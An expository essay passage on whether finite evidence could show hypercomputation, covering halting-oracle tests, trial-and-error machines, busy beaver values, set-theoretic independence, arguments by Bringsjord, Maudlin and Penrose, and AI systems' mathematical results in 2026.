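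Any test ends after finitely many questions, and some Turing machine already has the right answers to those questions in its program. Eight billion yes-or-no answers fit into one gigabyte. If each question is whether a given program halts, and speed does not matter, the machine only needs to store the number of programs that halt, which takes thirty-three bits. It can run all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, then answer that the rest never halt.

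A finite record of a candidate's answers cannot prove that it is a Turing machine either, since some oracle machine would give the same answers. Finite evidence can still help settle the question, just as it helps scientists decide whether to accept a general law. They would have to judge which explanation of the record is most plausible, and that depends on how many of the answers anyone can check.

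### Testing a box that is said to be a halting oracle

Suppose an inventor presents a sealed box. We type in a program, and within a minute a light shows either "halts" or "never halts".

Before the test, the inventor must give rules that a clerk could follow for entering programs and reading the lights. Wolpert and Korbel point out that the same physical system can often count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how an observer translates its states into symbols. An inventor who could choose the translation after learning the right answers could interpret any lamp's flickering as those answers.

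The obvious way to check an answer is to run the program.

| The box's answer | What the program really does | What running it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | The answer is right, once the program stops |
| Halts | Runs for ever | Nothing, however long we wait |
| Never halts | Halts | The answer is wrong, once the program stops |
| Never halts | Runs for ever | Nothing, however long we wait |

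Tozzi (2026), in *Persistence and Computational Observability in the Halting Problem*, measured how slowly this kind of evidence accumulates in a simulated sample of 240 runs. Of these, 160 eventually stopped and 80 were still running after a million steps. After 100 steps, an observer would have seen only two of the 160 stop. After 300,000 steps, the observer would have seen 147 stop but could not have distinguished the other 13 from the 80 that kept going.

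We can sometimes confirm a "never halts" answer by proof. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem never halts, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. But a Turing machine that goes through all possible proofs from the same axioms would eventually find any proof that we find. An ordinary machine could therefore reach every answer we can confirm, whether by running the program or by proof, so only answers we cannot confirm would set the box apart.

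A long run of correct answers would still be informative. If the box had given thousands of verdicts that surprised the experts, and later proofs or halting runs had confirmed them all, it would be reasonable to trust its next verdict on a similar program and to conclude that it contained information or a method that mathematicians lacked. But that method might be a very good algorithm, and the record would give little evidence about how the box would perform on programs much harder than those in the test.

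Oracles higher in the series of Turing jumps are even harder to test. A box of degree 0″ should be able to decide whether there are infinitely many twin primes, but no finite search can confirm or refute either answer. Penrose argues that mathematical understanding lies above all these levels, so scores on such tests could not establish his conclusion.

### Machines that may change their answers

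In 1965 Putnam and the mathematician E. Mark Gold independently studied what are now called trial-and-error machines. These are ordinary Turing machines that can change their answer any finite number of times. The last answer counts, but nothing marks it as the last. Ord's machine, which runs all programs in rotation, is a simple example because it changes each answer at most once.

With unlimited revisions, these machines can settle on the right answers to exactly the problems that a machine with a halting oracle can solve.

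- **From oracle to trial and error.** Take any program that uses a halting oracle. A trial-and-error machine runs it repeatedly, replacing the oracle's answers with its own current guesses. A run that halts consults the oracle only finitely often, so at some point all the relevant guesses are right, and the output stops changing.
- **From trial and error to oracle.** A machine with a halting oracle can ask whether a given trial-and-error machine will ever change its first answer. If so, it runs the machine until the change and asks the same about the new answer. It continues until the oracle's reply is "no", and then it has the final answer.

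Turing's theorem concerns machines whose first answer is final. Revising answers therefore does not contradict the theorem or show hypercomputation, even if a community of mathematicians eventually gets every halting question right that way. Better evidence would be a person who gave final verdicts on ever harder programs and never had to withdraw one, but even this would be difficult to recognise. A box could run each program for a minute and show "never halts" if the program had not stopped. It would look just like an oracle until somebody ran one of those programs for longer and saw it halt.

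### The busy beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function in 1962 as a simple example of an uncomputable function. It concerns all the Turing machines that have n states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a blank tape. Some of these machines run forever. Among those that halt, S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine takes, and Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s that any machine leaves on the tape.

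If we knew S(n), we could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that never stops. A Turing machine that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem. A machine with a halting oracle can compute S(n) by finding out which n-state machines halt and running those to the end.

A trial-and-error machine can also approach S(n), by running all the n-state machines and raising its estimate whenever one halts after more steps than any before it. People searched for the values in much the same way. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states, the winner of a 1983 competition in Dortmund ran for 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody ever found one that took longer to halt, but for 35 years nobody could prove that none existed.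 Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would.

An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, proved the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024, and the proof assistant Coq has checked the proof. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*.

1. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but many differ only in unimportant ways. A systematic enumeration reduces them to 181,385,789.
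2. Each of these goes through a series of "deciders", programs that can settle whether certain kinds of machine halt. Some deciders detect loops. Most of the others look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no way out.
3. Thirteen machines defeated all the deciders and needed individual proofs. One of them enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

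This result shows that a perfect score may be weak evidence of exceeding Turing's limit. An ordinary computer could be programmed to run any five-state machine for 47,176,870 steps and then display "never halts" if the machine is still running. It would be right about all 181,385,789 machines.

The sixth value is unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the current record dates from June 2025 and exceeds 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. The expression 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Then 10↑↑10↑↑8 is a tower with that many 10s, and the record exceeds a tower with 10↑↑10↑↑8 of them.

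To find the sixth value, somebody must also settle whether a machine called Antihydra halts. It in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it will never halt, but nobody had proved this as of September 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research report, *TMBR* (2026), counts 797 unsolved six-state machines at the end of that month, down from 964 on 8 September, and credits AI systems with much of the reduction.

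### Where standard set theory stops

S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine can take before halting, starting from a blank tape. If the usual axioms of mathematics, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory (ZF), are consistent, they cannot determine S(n) once n is large enough. A Turing machine can go through all proofs from ZF and halt if it finds a contradiction. Suppose this machine has n states and ZF proves that S(n) is some number m. ZF could then prove that the machine does not halt in its first m steps, and therefore that it never halts. But this would prove ZF's own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

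Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF cannot settle. It has 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the improvements since then. The record was 432 states in August 2025 and fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. People used ChatGPT to find two of these four machines, and Claude to help formalise the last three. In November, GPT-6 Astra helped find a 192-state machine that halts only if another set theory, New Foundations, is inconsistent (theHigherGeometer, 2026). New Foundations is weaker than ZF, so this machine does not lower the record for ZF.

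If ZF is consistent, it therefore cannot prove the value of S(n) for any n of 215 or more. The true threshold may be much lower. Aaronson had conjectured that ZF fails at 20 states. In a comment on his blog post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he wrote that he ought to lower his estimate, though he had no idea where the threshold was. The five-state proof shows only that the threshold is at least six.

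### Bringsjord's argument from human progress

The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues used the busy beaver function to argue that human minds hypercompute. *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006) starts from Gödel's suggestion that the power of the human mind may be "converging to infinity". The paper calls its argument "formidable, not conclusive". *Hypercomputing Minds* (Hertel, 2020) states the argument's two main assumptions, from which the contradiction follows roughly like this.

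1. Suppose that every person is equivalent to some Turing machine, and that none of these machines is more complex than some fixed limit k.
2. Suppose also that if people can work out Σ(n), they can eventually work out Σ(n + 1).
3. People know Σ(1), so by the second assumption they can eventually reach Σ(n) for every n.
4. Only finitely many machines are within the limit k. If people reach every value, at least one of these machines must match people who reach arbitrarily large n. Assuming that anyone who can work out one value can also work out the earlier ones, this machine computes Σ. But no Turing machine does.

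The two assumptions therefore contradict each other, and Bringsjord keeps the one about human progress.

The limit k makes this more than a restatement of the claim that minds exceed machines. Without it, each generation could be equivalent to a Turing machine with a longer table of values. With it, a finite record could in principle refute the first assumption. A machine with k states cannot give the correct value of Σ(n) for every n much above k, because adding a few states would turn it into a machine that prints more 1s than Σ allows. Correct values well beyond k would therefore rule out all machines of that size. But people have found Σ(n) only up to n = 5, and a Turing machine that simulated a human brain would need far more than five states.

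There is some historical support for the assumption about progress. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless", but Brady later solved it, and Brady's pessimism about five states was also wrong. However, two failed predictions are weak evidence for an infinite series of successes. The sixth value is also too large for anyone to write out in ordinary decimal notation, so "working out" a value must include describing it in some other way.

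Hertel treats his own work on the five-state machines as further evidence for Bringsjord's claim. His method records the tape on either side of the head as two whole numbers and looks for a pattern. For example, one machine keeps returning to the same state with the left-hand number equal to 3, then 15, then 63, always one less than a power of 4. A program then proves by induction that the pattern continues forever. Hertel settled 1,468,620 of 1,676,482 difficult machines this way. But a computer found these proofs, so they show what algorithms can do. A Turing machine that went through every possible Coq proof would eventually find the complete five-state result too.

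The most serious difficulty is the threshold for set theory. At 215 states, if not sooner, people can continue only by adopting new axioms, and they must know that these axioms do not lead to false values. They would have to keep adding axioms for ever, because any fixed list eventually fails. Lucas needed the same unlimited ability to win every round of his contest with the mechanist. The assumption about progress therefore presupposes the kind of insight the argument is supposed to establish.

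According to a published review, *A new Gödelian argument* devotes considerable space to answering objections. Those answers have not won the general agreement that proofs of uncomputability usually do. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, written for a planned debate book with Bringsjord on the other side, argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition uncomputable, and that no such argument has been generally accepted.

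### Behaviour and the physics behind it

The philosopher Tim Maudlin asked how we could learn anything about physics from Gödel's theorem. He argued that all the evidence for a physical theory comes down to where bodies are and how they move. So in *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995), a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, he looks for a movement that a mathematician can make and no computer can reproduce, such as typing answers to questions.

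No movement Penrose makes could show that he exceeds Turing's limit. He could not understand a question that took 100,000 years to ask, so the number of conversations he could have is finite, and a computer could store his reply at every point in each of them. The computer would understand nothing, and nobody could build it in practice, but it would answer exactly as he does. Penrose had discussed a similar objection and replied that a computer might match human output by chance, though this was extremely unlikely. Maudlin points out that the computer would not be matching him by chance, because its stored answers are the right ones.

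Copeland's reply to the argument from finite brains also applies here, because there may be no way to fill in the table except by consulting Penrose himself. Someone could then predict that any computer built without such help would eventually be recognizable as a computer. This is a reasonable empirical prediction about which programs people can find, but it does not show that no suitable program exists.

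Maudlin also considers a weaker claim, that the brain's inner workings are uncomputable but its output is computable. He imagines a super-mathematician who checks one by one that every whole number is a sum of four squares and then answers "yes". No Turing machine can finish infinitely many checks, but one can print "yes", and ordinary mathematicians can reach the same answer by proof. A brain could therefore contain uncomputable physics that no examination of its answers would reveal. Maudlin concludes that Penrose cannot infer this weaker claim from mathematical ability, because mathematics bears on the motion of bodies only through behaviour.

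This seems right about conversations and examinations, but researchers could also look for uncomputable physics directly in the brain by comparing neurons with a computer simulation of them. If the two differed, the most likely explanations would be measurement errors or computable physics missing from the simulation.

Agreement among mathematicians is another problem for explanations based on collapse. Maudlin notes that if their conclusions depended on exactly when random collapses happened in their brains, they would often disagree. If they agree, the exact timing probably makes no difference, and a computable theory of collapse would work just as well. Penrose could reply that an uncomputable rule, unlike a random one, might lead mathematicians to the same answer, but he would have to provide that rule.

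### Support from a well-confirmed theory

Evidence for hypercomputation might come indirectly, from a theory that succeeds elsewhere. In 1986 the physicists Robert Geroch and James Hartle considered whether a physical theory could predict uncomputable numbers. They called a number measurable if a technician with finite instructions and enough raw materials could determine it to any requested accuracy. This definition resembles that of a computable number, but with an experiment in place of a program. Whether every measurable number is computable depends on the laws of physics.

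Geroch and Hartle's main example came from quantum gravity. Some approaches calculate a quantity by adding up contributions from all possible four-dimensional spaces. This requires a list of the spaces without repetitions, which a program might be unable to produce because no algorithm can determine in every case whether two descriptions give the same space. Geroch and Hartle did not prove that the resulting numbers are uncomputable, but they argued that physicists could use such a theory even if they were. Physicists might calculate a prediction to within ten per cent, test it, and then need a new mathematical idea to reach one per cent.

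Penrose's toy universe shows how this could lead to evidence for an oracle. Its inhabitants could test the law on millions of programs whose behaviour they already knew. If the law always held and no simpler one fitted the results, they would have good reason to trust it for programs they could not check. This evidence would fall short of proof, as it does for other physical laws.

Measurements alone could not show that the universe is uncomputable, because a computable theory can match any finite set of them to within their errors. An uncomputable theory would have to be better in some other way, such as by being much simpler. A theory's success does not confirm every exact quantity in its equations, as Gisin's version of classical mechanics illustrates. A theory that put an oracle in the brain would also have to explain how the oracle's answers survive neural noise.

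### The mathematics AI systems proved in 2026

AI systems run on digital computers, so their results show what computation can achieve. In 2026 those results expanded to cover much more of research mathematics. Gasarch's *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Gasarch had expected a computer search for a larger version of an earlier example, but the proof took a completely different approach. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems. That result may let computers solve some problems faster, but it does not expand the set of problems they can solve.

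Philosophers in the dispute over Penrose seem not to have drawn on these results yet. The nearest discussion is in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which argues that machines can never have general intelligence because nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a system as complex as the brain. Their argument does not depend on the brain being uncomputable. They dismiss high benchmark scores partly because the test questions may have leaked into the training data, but concede that flawed benchmarks do not prove their own thesis. Leaked answers cannot explain a proof of something nobody had proved before, although a new proof doesn't directly address their claim about open-ended situations.

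Penrose's argument implies that for any AI system that we can know is sound, there is a sentence stating that some computation never halts, which we can establish and the system cannot. It does not imply that this sentence will be a famous conjecture or that computers will prove fewer theorems than people, so a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis, Goldbach's conjecture and every other theorem that mathematicians have ever cared about without contradicting him. Penrose also wrote that a computer's lack of consciousness should show itself "after a sufficiently long interrogation", but he set no limit on the length, so no finite series of successes by a computer can refute this claim.

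The results do weaken one consideration in his favour. People who think that original mathematics requires a kind of understanding no computer can have must now explain how computers produce so much of it. They might answer that a correct proof is not the same as understanding. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...*, reports that experts struggled to follow OpenAI's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. But computers now explain proofs too. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recounts that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable account of OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture and got one.
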